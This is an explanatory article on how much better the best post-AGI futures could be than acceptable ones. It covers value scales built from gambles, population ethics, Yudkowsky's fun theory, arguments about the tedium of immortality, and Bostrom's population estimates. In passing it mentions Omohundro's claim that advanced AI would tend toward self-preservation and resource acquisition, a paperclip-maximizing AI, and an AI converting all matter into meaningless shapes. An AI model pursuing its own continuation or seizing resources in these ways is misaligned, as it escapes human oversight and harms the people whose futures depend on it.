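# Fun theory and how much better the best post-AGI futures could be than acceptable ones

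## What is being compared, and how can a whole future be given a number?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Most writing on its dangers is about whether humanity would survive its arrival. In a smaller body of work, philosophers and AI safety researchers assume that humanity does survive and compare the futures that might follow. In some, people would be safe, free and well off. Others might come close to the best that physics allows. The researchers disagree about how much better the second kind would be. If the difference is small, avoiding catastrophe secures most of what is at stake. If it is very large, a future that nearly everyone would welcome could still be a great loss. The debate draws on population ethics, decision theory and fun theory, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of what would make very long and very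 capable lives worth living.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a choice between a guaranteed "common-sense utopia" and a gamble. In the utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. War is gone, nature is restored, and there is very little suffering among animals or digital minds. The gamble has a 0.001% chance of producing a future close to the best achievable one and a 99.999% chance of human extinction. Most people would presumably choose the utopia. But on theories where value grows in proportion to the resources a civilization uses, the gamble is vastly better, because the utopia stays within one solar system while the best future could fill billions of galaxies.

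Suppose the gamble's chance of success rises from 0.001% to 60%, or to 99%. A person who first chose the utopia may at some point switch to the gamble, and the chance at which they switch shows how much they think the utopia is worth compared with the best future.

### The range of outcomes

Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who write about the risks of advanced AI, sort possible futures of the reachable universe into seven classes. The reachable universe is the part of space that a civilization from Earth could in principle get to before meeting the cosmic horizon or the defended borders of an alien civilization.

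| Class | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | The future realizes at least 95% of its potential value. |
| Weak Utopia | The future loses more than 5% of that value, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with computers that run splendid, merely human civilizations, where people fulfil their potential and pointless misfortune is far rarer. |
| Pretty Good | Worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as using the same computers to run lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person of about 2022. |
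| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good, no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience. |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience. An AI might, for example, turn all matter into tiny, meaningless molecular shapes. |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but short of Strong Dystopia. |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible. |

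Only the top class, Strong Utopia, has a numerical boundary. Examples set the floors for Weak Utopia and Pretty Good, and outcomes worse than an empty universe count as bad. The scheme therefore ranks the classes but doesn't specify how much better one is than another. Two people could agree on every boundary and still disagree about whether a Pretty Good future captures a third of the value of a Strong Utopia or a billionth. Soares's rough probabilities for the classes don't settle this either.

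Moorhouse and MacAskill compare futures by the distances between their values. They give the value 1 to the *best feasible future*, which is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. They give the value 0 to *extinction*, in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. A future worth more than 0.9 is *near-best*, or a "eutopia", and one worth more than 0.5 is *mostly great*. The halfway mark has no special importance, because a move from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as a move from 0.45 to 0.55.

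A percentile depends on whose probability distribution is used. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, specifies an observer who knows far more than anyone does today but still cannot foresee the results of chaotic processes. This is meant to keep the standard fixed. If the standard moved with current prospects, a policy that improved every possible outcome would also raise the standard, and humanity could never get closer to it.

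Soares and Bensinger use a different top mark, the future's full potential. The best possible use of the reachable universe may have less than a one in ten thousand chance of happening. If so, the best feasible future falls short of the full potential, possibly by a lot, and an ordinary good future looks better when compared with the best feasible future than with the full potential.

*Acceptable* futures fall short of these heights but are clearly better than extinction, and most people today would welcome them. Common-sense utopia is one example. In another, the *ten-billion-per-star future*, AI serves ordinary human values, people settle every reachable star, and ten billion happy humans live around each. In the *Pretty Good future*, which is the minimum for the class of that name, all reachable resources go to running lives about as good as a fairly happy person's in 2022.

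The three futures differ enormously in scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. If each galaxy has about a hundred billion stars and each star supports ten billion people, about 2 × 10³¹ people could be alive at a time, or 2 × 10²⁰ times the population of common-sense utopia. The Pretty Good future could be much larger still, since ten billion people need only a tiny fraction of a star's output and in that future nothing goes to waste.

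People in common-sense utopia are wonderfully happy. The Pretty Good future has far more people, but they are only fairly happy by present standards. Ranking the two therefore requires a position on how to trade off the number of lives against how well each one goes. If value is the sum of everyone's happiness, common-sense utopia falls far below the minimum for a Pretty Good future and belongs in the class labelled Conscious Meh, even though most people today would call it paradise.

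### Measuring a future by gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill use comparisons between risky prospects to define what it means for one future to be worth, say, 0.3 of another. Suppose a coin toss will bring either eutopia or early extinction. If this gamble is better than getting some other future for certain, then eutopia is, on their definition, more than twice as good as that future. If it is not better, eutopia is at most twice as good.

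MacAskill gives the general rule. Take any future F. Compare F for certain with a gamble that has a probability p of the best feasible future and a probability 1 − p of extinction. Find the p at which the two are equally good. The value of F is then that p:

v(F) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A person can narrow down the figure by comparing gambles with different odds. Someone who prefers a gamble with a 99% chance of success to a guaranteed common-sense utopia, but prefers the utopia to a gamble with a 50% chance, values the utopia between 0.5 and 0.99. If they find the two options equally good at 80%, they value the utopia at 0.8.

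The choice of 0 and 1 is a convention, like using water's freezing and boiling points for the Celsius scale. Other anchors would change the numbers but not the ratios between differences in value. The method also gives a negative value to a dystopia D that is worse than extinction. One looks for the probability q at which certain extinction is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance q of the best feasible future and D otherwise. Setting the gamble's expected value, q + (1 − q) × v(D), equal to 0 gives v(D) = −q / (1 − q). D is therefore worth −1 if q is 50%, and −9 if q is 90%.

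The number depends on the moral theory that supplies the ranking. In an illustrative table, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 on theories that put a ceiling on value and 0.0001 on a theory without one. The break-even chance of the best future is therefore 80% with a ceiling and one in ten thousand without. The real value without a ceiling would be even lower than 0.0001, because their essay puts an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way at one 20-billionth of the best feasible future on such a theory, and common-sense utopia takes up one solar system. According to MacAskill, none of this requires objective moral facts, since a sceptic can replace the correct ranking with the preferences he or she would have after ideal reflection.

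The method requires the ranking of prospects to satisfy the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. Their theory concerns one person's preferences, and MacAskill applies it to an impartial ranking of prospects as better or worse. Each axiom is rejected by some moral theories.

*Completeness* is the assumption that, of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. Many philosophers deny this. A future rich in art but poor in comfort might be neither better nor worse than one rich in comfort but poor in art, nor exactly as good. Other theories don't use a concept of impartial goodness at all, so they contain no ranking to complete. MacAskill concedes that completeness is a very substantive assumption, though he points to work by Erik Carlson showing that some incomplete rankings still allow measurement.

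*Transitivity* means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The usual challenge to it uses a long series of pains. A year of slightly milder agony seems worse than a day of agony, a century of something milder again seems worse than that year, and so on down to a faint headache that lasts for aeons. Some people accept every step but still hold that the headache is better than the day of agony, so they have to give up transitivity.

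*Continuity* is the condition that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. It fails in theories that place one kind of good or evil absolutely above another. Suppose the best feasible future is better than a guaranteed utopia, but any risk of extinction, however small, makes a gamble worse than that utopia. Then a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise, is worse than the utopia whenever p is below 1 and better when p is 1. No value of p makes the two equally good, so the utopia cannot be given a number.

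*Independence* is the condition that if A is better than B, then a given chance of A is better than the same chance of B, provided that what happens otherwise is the same in both cases. Theories that give extra weight to a gamble's worst outcomes tend to violate it. For example, someone might rank a guaranteed utopia above a 90% chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. In a world that is probably doomed anyway, the same person might rank a 9% chance of the best future above a 10% chance of the utopia. Independence rules out this reversal because the second pair of prospects is the first pair with every chance of success cut to a tenth.

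Where all four axioms hold, the ranking of prospects matches their *expected value*, the sum over possible outcomes of each outcome's probability times its value. A person who accepts the axioms and prefers the utopia in the opening case to the 0.001% gamble therefore values the utopia at more than 0.00001. Refusing the gamble is consistent with maximizing expected value, and the remaining question is whether that valuation fits the person's other beliefs about value. Critics who call it fanatical to prefer the gamble may be rejecting an axiom, or they may think the utopia is worth a larger share of the best future's value.

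### Two senses of "dominates"

The claim that the best futures dominate can mean that they are worth many times more than acceptable ones, or that they account for most of the expected value when each future's value is weighted by its probability. These claims are easy to confuse, but either can be true while the other is false.

In an invented example, the chance of extinction stays at 20%, and survival leads either to an acceptable future or to a near-best one, which for simplicity has a value of 1.

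| Chance of acceptable future | Its value | Chance of near-best future | Expected value | Share from near-best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.9% | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.00899 | 11% |
| 70% | 0.01 | 10% | 0.107 | 93% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 60% | 0.76 | 79% |

In the top row the near-best future is a hundred times as good as the acceptable one and still supplies only about a ninth of the expected value, because it is 799 times less likely. Raise its chance to 10%, as in the middle row, and it supplies nearly everything. In the bottom row it is only a quarter better than the acceptable future and provides most of the expected value all the same, simply by being likely. The general condition is short. With two good outcomes, the near-best future supplies more than half of the expected value when

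(chance of near-best) / (chance of acceptable) > (value of acceptable) / (value of near-best)

A value ratio of a billion to one therefore does not support the argument on its own. If acceptable futures are more than a billion times as likely as the best ones, they still account for most of the total expected value.

If the best feasible future is defined as the one at the 99.99th percentile, then, ties aside, the chance of a future at least that good is one in ten thousand by definition. The number of futures that come close to the best can still vary. Half of all survivable futures might score above 0.9 on one theory and hardly any on another, even if both theories define the best in the same way. Claims about expected value therefore have to concern near-best or mostly-great futures as a group.

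### How many lives, and what makes a life go well

Much of the disagreement about v(F) comes from *population ethics*, the branch of moral philosophy that evaluates populations of different sizes. A small example shows how the main positions differ. Future A contains 100 people, each with a wellbeing of 50, and future B contains 10,000 people, each with a wellbeing of 2.

On the *total view*, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. A scores 5,000 and B scores 20,000, so B is better, even though each person in it is much worse off. By this measure, common-sense utopia misses nearly all the value achievable in the cosmos because its scale is so small.

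*Critical-level views* count the wellbeing in each life above some positive threshold and subtract any shortfall below it. With a threshold of 5, A scores 4,500 and B scores −30,000. A vast population of mildly happy beings can therefore be worse than no population, even if they are all glad to be alive.

On *variable-value views*, a population's value depends on both its total and its average wellbeing. In typical versions, an extra life adds nearly its full wellbeing when the population is small, and less and less as the population grows. Once populations are large enough, average wellbeing determines most comparisons, which favours A.

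On *person-affecting views*, how good an outcome is depends on how it affects particular people. On a common version, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone, and a person who never exists loses nothing by not existing. If A and B contain entirely different people, neither is better for anybody, and many holders of the view would decline to rank them, which conflicts with completeness. Extinction is still terrible for the people it kills, but the billions of galaxies left empty add little or nothing to the loss. Common-sense utopia may therefore come close to the best future if people now alive get to live in it, and the 0.001% gamble looks dreadful.

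All four positions assume some measure of how well a life goes, and Moorhouse and MacAskill list three accounts of wellbeing. According to *hedonism*, wellbeing depends only on conscious experience, and pleasant experience raises it while unpleasant experience lowers it. According to the *objective list* view, goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty also make a life better, beyond the pleasure they give. According to *preference satisfaction*, wellbeing is getting what one wants, in some sense of "wants" that defenders of the view try to refine.

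The three accounts mostly agree about today's world, because money, health and education tend to bring people pleasure, worthwhile pursuits and more of what they want. That agreement depends on how humans happen to be built. A civilization that could design minds could make one that is permanently blissful but knows nothing and has no friends, or one that gets everything it wants but feels hardly anything. A hedonist would score the blissful mind near the top, while a believer in an objective list might think it close to worthless.

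### Ranking and choosing

Even if every future could be given a number, the numbers alone would not determine what people should do. MacAskill says he does not hold that people should always bring about the most value, whatever the means or the sacrifice. Other considerations also count, such as special obligations to people alive now. He also distinguishes hoping for an outcome from choosing it. If common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.6, then a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction is the better prospect, and an onlooker with no say should hope that the world faces the gamble. It could still be very wrong for anyone to impose it, because it would risk the lives of everyone on Earth, most of whom never agreed to it.

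## What is fun theory, and how much better than today does it say life could be?

The best feasible future could surpass common-sense utopia by containing more people. It could also surpass it by containing better lives, if a life can be far better than that of a wonderfully happy human being. Yudkowsky's fun theory gives reasons to think it can.

Yudkowsky set out fun theory in blog posts in December 2008 and January 2009. *The Fun Theory Sequence*, an index on LessWrong, the online forum that now hosts the posts, lists 26 of them. By "fun" he means whatever makes a life absorbing and worthwhile for the person living it, including hard work, friendship and discovery.

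### Why utopias sound dull

The posts answer an old complaint that imagined paradises are unappealing. George Orwell wrote that the Christian heaven, as writers usually portray it, "would attract nobody". LessWrong's *Fun Theory* overview page extends his point to secular utopias of constant peace and rest. Opponents of life extension often treat the prospect of endless boredom as a decisive objection. Yudkowsky also worried that people who can't imagine a future they would enjoy might lose the motivation to work for one.

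In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his summary of the posts, he traces part of the problem to the moment writers choose to describe. An exhausted peasant would be overjoyed to hear he will never have to work again, but he might feel differently after two months of idleness. A fairer test is a typical day for someone who has lived in the utopia for a while.

Yudkowsky argues in *Eutopia is Scary* (2009) that a much better future would make people today uncomfortable precisely because it is better, whereas writers try to make utopia comforting. He thinks Benjamin Franklin, brought into our time, would be delighted by some things and horrified by others, and that some of the horror would be a reaction to progress. One reader asked how anybody could know this, since Franklin might be horrified because some things have got worse. If either progress or decline could cause the horror, the first reactions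 of people today are weak evidence of how good a future is. This matters for acceptable futures, which count as acceptable partly because most people today would welcome them.

### Challenge and self-reliance

*High Challenge* (2008) starts from the prediction that machines will one day do all the work. People could fill their time with computer games, but good games contain difficult tasks, so someone will write programs to help players through them. It would then be simpler to make the games easy in the first place. This process ends with a person staring forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". Yudkowsky concludes that technology should remove low-quality work to make room for high-quality work.

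He separates goals worth reaching from goals worth pursuing. Suppose a researcher has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer, and an alien superintelligence offers one for thirty dollars. The researcher should take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs the pleasure of solving the problem. But a cure can be found only once, and a civilization that lasts for millions of years needs activities that are worth doing for their own sake, whether or not they ever end.

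Such activities require real effort and a real chance of failure. A runner wants to race real opponents, win by her own strength, and be conscious while she does it. A button that awards victory would give her none of this. Yudkowsky rejects the alternative, a mind that passively experiences bliss, because he doesn't want to become one. A hedonist has no reason to share that preference. One commenter on the posts found permanent bliss less horrifying than an eternity of proving theorems that make nobody's life easier.

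*Living By Your Own Strength* (2008) extends the idea to tools. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, while people today depend on devices they don't understand and couldn't make. Yudkowsky accepts that specialization keeps the present economy running, but thinks a civilization with plenty to spare could let people acquire strengths for themselves. Readers objected that hunter-gatherers divided their labour too, and that buying a good tool frees a person to learn something more interesting than toolmaking. These objections are stronger against prescribing one kind of good life than against the narrower claim that a future in which people grow steadily more helpless would be missing something.

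### Fun space

A life of challenges requires enough challenges to last. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky considers whether they would run out, using the example of Peer, a human mind running on a computer in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer has studied the brain for 67 years, written more than three hundred comic operas and contributed to group theory. Now he has altered himself to enjoy carving table legs, and has made 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky finds the scene horrifying. If there is nothing better to do than this after a few centuries of science and art, then there are few worthwhile activities.

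He calls the full range of enjoyable activities *fun space*. Novelty matters because learning uses up fun. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube for the first time may discover that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest in place, or that some arrangements can't be reached. A second cube is still enjoyable but teaches less. A faster learner exhausts each kind of puzzle sooner, which suggests that intelligence reduces the total fun available.

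Yudkowsky answers that intelligence also opens up new puzzles. Chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a human, but they can't understand a Rubik's Cube. For any mind, the enjoyable problems lie between the trivial and the impossible. As the mind learns, some problems become too easy and others come within reach. For example, a person who has solved the cube will find it easier to invent group theory.

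The number of problems a mind can represent grows exponentially with its size, because N bits can form 2^N patterns. Most of those problems would be too easy, too hard or too similar to others, so fun space, the set of worthwhile activities, must grow more slowly. Yudkowsky argues that even if it grew only in proportion to N², nobody could use it up while staying at one level of intelligence. For example, if the number of activities were exactly N², a mind with 10¹⁴ bits would have 10²⁸ of them, enough to last about 10²⁴ years at one an hour.

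The weakness of this argument is that new problems need not contain new lessons. That 845 times 109 is 92,105 may be new to someone, but it is not exciting. Yudkowsky therefore looks for an inexhaustible supply of deep insights, and finds a suggestive example in the *Busy Beaver* problem. The problem is to find the largest number of steps that a very simple idealized computer with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. For one to four states, the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. For five states, the answer is 47,176,870, which mathematicians only suspected when Yudkowsky wrote and proved in 2024. No single program can compute the answer for every number of states, because it could then decide whether any given computation ever stops, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible.

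So no finite method captures the behaviour of all these machines, and larger ones keep requiring new ideas. Yudkowsky calls the argument suggestive and admits that few people would want to spend eternity studying such machines. A commenter raised a harder problem. Once people can copy insights between brains, a discovery may feel like an achievement only if nobody has made it before, so everyone would draw on the same supply of discoveries. People could still invent puzzles, but the commenter saw no reason to think the thousandth arbitrary puzzle is better than the thousandth table leg.

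Access to fun space also depends on the kind of mind exploring it. In *Artificial Fun* (2016), Soenke Ziesche and Roman Yampolskiy combine Yudkowsky's idea with Yampolskiy's earlier work on the enormous variety of possible minds, and ask which non-boring activities each type of mind could perform. Like Yudkowsky, they connect fun with novelty. They also draw on the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued that advanced AI systems would tend towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. Three of these tendencies lead to new things, because efficiency calls for better algorithms, acquisition for new resources, and creativity for new concepts.

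### Boredom as a value

An AI could seek novelty without valuing it, however. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It would put a lot of thought into finding better methods at first, search less as the improvements got smaller, and eventually repeat the best method it knew until the end of time. Omohundro's tendencies would have made it explore, but its future would contain almost nothing a human would recognize as fun.

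Humans value a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, even if boredom first evolved to make them explore. Yudkowsky lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. An alien species without human boredom might spend its whole history replaying the best level of the best video game it had found. His later post "Value is Fragile" generalizes the point.

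The value he describes applies only to some kinds of novelty. People don't need variety in breathing or in the laws of physics, and growing bored with learning from evidence would seriously harm a person. The novelty that matters lies between such basic processes and general principles, in activities that can teach something new, which excludes changes like recolouring the pixels of a game.

Some readers doubted that this describes people in general. One wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and that when they want a new car, it is often for the status. Another contrasted players who race the same go-karts thousands of times with players who always need a new and more complicated game. If both groups are living well, a future built for the second would spend far more resources on each person without being better for the first. One reply is that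 most lives change more from year to year than they seem to. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the changes have to involve learning.

### How fast must a life improve?

People get used to good fortune, a tendency that psychologists call the *hedonic treadmill*. In early studies, lottery winners did not report being significantly happier than average after a few years, or even months. Accident victims with severed spinal cords remained less happy than other people, but adapted much better than they had expected. In *Continuous Improvement* (2009), Yudkowsky suggests that this tendency evolved because animals that stay content with what they have tend to leave fewer descendants.

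One option is to remove the hedonic treadmill from the human mind. Yudkowsky hesitates to do this because good events may be good partly by contrast with lesser ones, and because the change comes close to tampering with boredom. He asks instead whether a life could improve fast enough to stay ahead of the treadmill.

He begins by jokingly supposing that an orgasm releases one microgram of neurotransmitters with the density of water, and that each year's best must release 10% more than the previous year's. A ball of that density collapses into a black hole at about 10⁸ times the mass of the sun, or roughly 10⁴⁷ micrograms. The amount released would reach that mass in about 1,140 years, so his figure of under 1,200 is correct.

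A redesigned brain could store the intensity of pleasure as a number. The standard 64-bit format goes up to about 10³⁰⁸, enough for some 7,450 years of 10% annual increases, and larger formats would allow more. Yudkowsky adds that flipping one bit could make a mind at one unit of pleasure 10¹⁵⁴ times happier, but that factor actually applies to a mind at two units. At exactly one, the flip gives infinity. These calculations don't show whether a larger stored number would *feel* better, and Yudkowsky says he doesn't know. If it would, a small amount of matter could hold almost unlimited pleasure. If each unit of pleasure needs its own neuron, the supply of matter limits how much pleasure is possible.

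He assumes such a limit in his main calculation. The value of a year grows with the cube of the size of the mind living it, and each year has to be 2% better than the one before. The mind must then grow by about 0.66% a year, or tenfold every 349 years. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the mind would use up all of them after 80 tenfold steps, or about 28,000 years.

The multiplication is right, but it starts with a mind of a single atom. A human brain has about 10²⁶ atoms, which leaves 54 tenfold steps and reduces the lifespan to roughly 19,000 years. Having less matter makes surprisingly little difference. With only a twentieth of the atoms, the lifespan would be about 450 years shorter, and sharing the atoms equally among ten billion people would shorten each life by about 3,500 years.

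In general, if value grows as the k-th power of the mind's size, the yearly improvement is g, and the mind can grow to R times its original size, the lifespan is

T = k × ln(R) / ln(1 + g)

With R set at 10⁵⁴, the assumptions about k and g have a large effect.

| Value grows in proportion to | Required yearly improvement | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| size of mind | 2% | 6,300 years |
| cube of size | 10% | 3,900 years |
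| cube of size | 2% | 19,000 years |
| cube of size | 0.1% | 370,000 years |

Nobody knows the right value of k, or whether a power law is the right form. Yudkowsky thinks fun grows faster than brain size, because human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzees', but humans have far more than four times the fun. He doubts that it grows faster than exponentially. Those limits still allow very different conclusions. If each extra bit doubled the available fun, a 2% yearly improvement would take only one new bit every 35 years, and matter would never be a practical constraint.

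Life could also last far longer if a fixed yearly gain were enough. A mind that added one human brain's worth of atoms a year would take 10⁵⁴ years to use up the observable universe. Yudkowsky notes that if the size of minds and the number of people both grow steadily, total resources must grow with the square of time, which is slower than the cubic growth in volume of a sphere expanding at the speed of light. A commenter pointed out that, on current physics, the information a sphere can hold grows only with its surface area, which is just enough for quadratic growth. This growth would still have to stop eventually, because humanity can reach only a finite number of galaxies.

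Several comments question whether life needs to keep improving. One reader thought that, because his memory is poor, he could be satisfied with a life that got better and worse at random, as long as the swings were large enough. Another suggested that pleasure could fade too slowly to notice and then rise sharply, giving repeated improvements without any overall growth.

The most damaging objection distinguishes boredom, which is getting tired of reading the same book every day, from habituation, which is getting a new book every day and no longer being pleased about it. If a civilization could remove habituation and keep the desire for new books, life would still need novelty, but it would no longer need to improve by a fixed percentage, and the 19,000-year limit would disappear. Yudkowsky is willing to remove something very similar. Twin studies suggest that genes strongly influence each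 person's usual level of happiness, and he would remove this influence "without a qualm" if no change of circumstances can overcome it. A reader with a low natural level of happiness objected that dissatisfaction was what made her create things.

Other readers called the exercise premature. Yudkowsky replied that people can lose the will to keep working if they see no good future to look forward to. That is a good reason to discuss the distant future, but it doesn't support the particular numbers.

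### Would a very long life become tedious?

The best-known philosophical argument against endless life, Bernard Williams's "The Makropulos Case" (1973), is much older than fun theory. It discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has taken an elixir and has been 42 for three hundred years. She has become cold and indifferent, and finally refuses another dose.

Williams thinks her boredom was inevitable. A person's reason to go on living comes from what he calls *categorical desires*, such as the wish to finish a book or raise a child. Unlike the desire for food, these don't depend on the assumption that one will be alive anyway. He argues that if a person's character stays fixed, everything that could happen and matter to her will eventually have happened. If her character changes enough to supply new desires, it is unclear why she should care now about that later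 person's life. He concludes that an endless life would become either tedious or, in the relevant sense, no longer hers.

Yudkowsky's large and growing minds face the second half of this dilemma. He answers that he wants to live one more day, that tomorrow he will want the same, and that each later self will be able to see a little further ahead. This gives each self a reason to care about the next, but Williams could reply that it gives the first self no reason to care about a galaxy-sized successor that shares almost none of its aims.

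John Martin Fischer (1994), in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad*, attacks the first half. He argues that some pleasures run out, such as climbing a mountain once to prove that one can, but others, including good food, music and sex, can be repeated indefinitely if suitably spaced. Donald Bruckner (2012), in *Against the Tedium of Immortality*, adds that memories fade, old desires return and people keep inventing new things to do. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* similarly argued that eating strawberries every six months may never match the first time, but the pleasure need not keep declining.

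These replies make endless life look bearable, but they are less useful for showing that it could keep getting better. Yudkowsky also can't rely on them fully, because he gives little weight to repetition that teaches nothing. But even if Williams's conclusion is correct, it limits only the length of lives and leaves open how good they can be before they end. If people tire of life after a thousand years, others can take their place. The future may lose very little value this way on the total view, but it could lose much more on a person-affecting view, because the newcomers' happiness doesn't benefit those who have run out of reasons to live.

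### Purpose when nothing needs doing

Even an interesting life might lack a point. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) examines a "solved world", in which technology can do everything that people now do for practical reasons. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs shallow redundancy. In deep redundancy, leisure loses its practical purpose too. Nobody needs to exercise to stay fit or study to acquire knowledge, because a machine can produce the same results directly. A robot might also look after children better than their parents do.

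Such a civilization could also alter minds, so Bostrom doesn't regard the feeling of boredom as a lasting obstacle. People could arrange to feel fascinated all the time, but this would not ensure that their lives deserved fascination. Peer is never bored with his table legs, yet many people would say his life has become less interesting.

Bostrom thinks a great deal of value would survive. People could still feel pleasure and have rich experiences, such as those of beauty and understanding. They could pursue activities for their own sake, or adopt goals that require their own effort, as players do in a game. Some purposes would also come from relationships and traditions. For example, a friend might want a song that you wrote yourself, which a machine couldn't write for you.

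The purpose people get from contributing is harder to replace. The philosopher Dietz (2023) considers the idea that a good life includes making a contribution, and that people therefore need adequate opportunities to make one. A world without disease or poverty offers fewer such opportunities. Yudkowsky accepts this in *31 Laws of Fun*, where he says that a true utopia will run low on victims to rescue, although people can still care about friends, truth and common projects. His cancer example implies that the loss is worth accepting, but on this one dimension a typical life in the best future might still be worse than that of a good doctor today. Any acceptable future in which AI does the necessary work would have the same problem, so it doesn't clearly change the gap between acceptable and best futures.

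Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Actually Possible*, describes a related difficulty in imagining how the best futures would differ from acceptable ones. Concrete utopias, with pleasant cities and healthy people, are easy to picture but can seem trivial given what is at stake. Sublime utopias are hard to describe because they lie beyond present understanding. He takes the best moments of ordinary lives as a hint that something far better is possible.

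### How far above ordinary life could the best lives be?

Fun theory gives reasons to think that life could be much better than a good life today, and that pleasure alone would not make it so. It doesn't establish how many times better the best life would be than an acceptable one. Taken literally, the cubic calculation implies that a mind that grows 10⁵⁴ times larger would end up with years 10¹⁶² times as good. But Yudkowsky assumed that value rises with the cube of size in order to estimate a lifespan, and he had no measurement to support the assumption.

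A commenter on the posts suspected that the real gains would soon level off, because a human brain can store only limited information about what a person wants. Once the future has satisfied those preferences, further improvement might be like calculating more digits of pi, where each digit matters less than the last. Another commenter replied that a short formula determines every digit of pi, and that a limited mind can likewise have preferences whose consequences it can't yet imagine. He added that if the digits stand for successive moments in time, a late one can matter as much as an early one.

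Evidence about human experience is limited. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy (2023), in *The Heavy-Tailed Valence Hypothesis*, propose that the intensity of human pleasure and pain varies by a factor of at least a hundred. Ordinary ten-point scales would hide this by putting very different experiences into the top few numbers. In a pilot survey, they asked 97 adults to compare the most intense pleasure they could remember with the second most intense, and to do the same for pain. Over half said the top experience was at least twice as intense.

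If the range were narrow, the two strongest experiences would tend to be close together, but large gaps are common in a heavy-tailed distribution, where a few extreme cases far exceed the rest. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also ran simulations, in which heavy-tailed distributions matched the answers better than narrow ones.

They describe the support as tentative, and more caution is warranted because the sample was small and the answers depend on memory and on people's ability to say what "twice as intense" means. The answers may also be too extreme to take at face value. In a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed model, the top value is at least double the second more than half the time only if the tail is so heavy that the average is infinite. Real experiences can't follow such a distribution all the way up. Some respondents may have exaggerated the gap, or the true distribution may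 have a different shape.

Yudkowsky observes that an unskilled torturer can cause more intense pain in thirty seconds than the most skilled lover can cause pleasure in thirty minutes. Most of the range of intensity in human experience may therefore be in pain rather than pleasure, so a wide range would be a stronger reason to prevent agony than to hope for extraordinary happiness. Minds designed for high welfare might not have this imbalance, but a survey of humans can't establish what such minds would feel.

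Even a reliable figure for the intensity of peak moments would not settle how much better whole lives could be. Suppose the best moments are a hundred times as intense as ordinary pleasant ones, and a redesigned mind could live at that level permanently. A simple hedonist would count its life as a hundred times better than an ordinary happy life of the same length. With equal numbers of people and no other differences, a future of ordinary happy lives would then have 0.01 times the value of a future of redesigned minds. On an objective-list view, the gap between the two could be much smaller.

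The same figure implies that a person who cares only about their own wellbeing should give up an ordinary happy life for a 2% chance of the ecstatic one and a 98% chance of immediate, painless death. Most people would refuse. They may be right that a hundredfold gain in intensity does not make a life go a hundred times better. Or they may be unable to appreciate what they are refusing, because nobody has ever lived such a life.

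## How many minds could a future hold, and does it matter whether simulated minds count?

The number of people a future could hold depends on how far a civilization spreads and on whether its members need biological bodies. A *simulated mind* runs on a computer, either as a copy of a human brain or as a new design. The light of one star could support far more simulated minds than humans. On the total view, simulated minds could account for nearly all the value of the future if their lives count.

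### Counting lives, star by star

Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star supports ten billion biological humans, the population at any one time is

10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ humans per star = 10²³ humans

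With one lifetime per century, each second of delay costs about 3 × 10¹³ lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10¹⁴.

For simulated minds, he replaced the ten billion humans with a calculation about computers. A planet-sized computer powered by a star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster could run

10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per mind = 10³⁸ minds

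Each second of delay now means about 10²⁹ fewer lives. Both computing figures are rough. Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* cites estimates of the brain's processing power as low as 10¹⁴ operations per second, which would allow a thousand times as many minds.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put humanity's survival ahead of settling space quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses less than one percent of what they could support. A utilitarian should therefore accept such a delay in exchange for a one-percentage-point increase in the chance that humanity survives to settle them.

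His later estimates, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), cover the whole future. He estimated 10¹⁶ lives if a billion people live on Earth for a billion years. For the accessible universe, he gave lower bounds of 10³⁴ years of biological life and 10⁵⁴ years of simulated life, or 10³² and 10⁵² lives of a century each.

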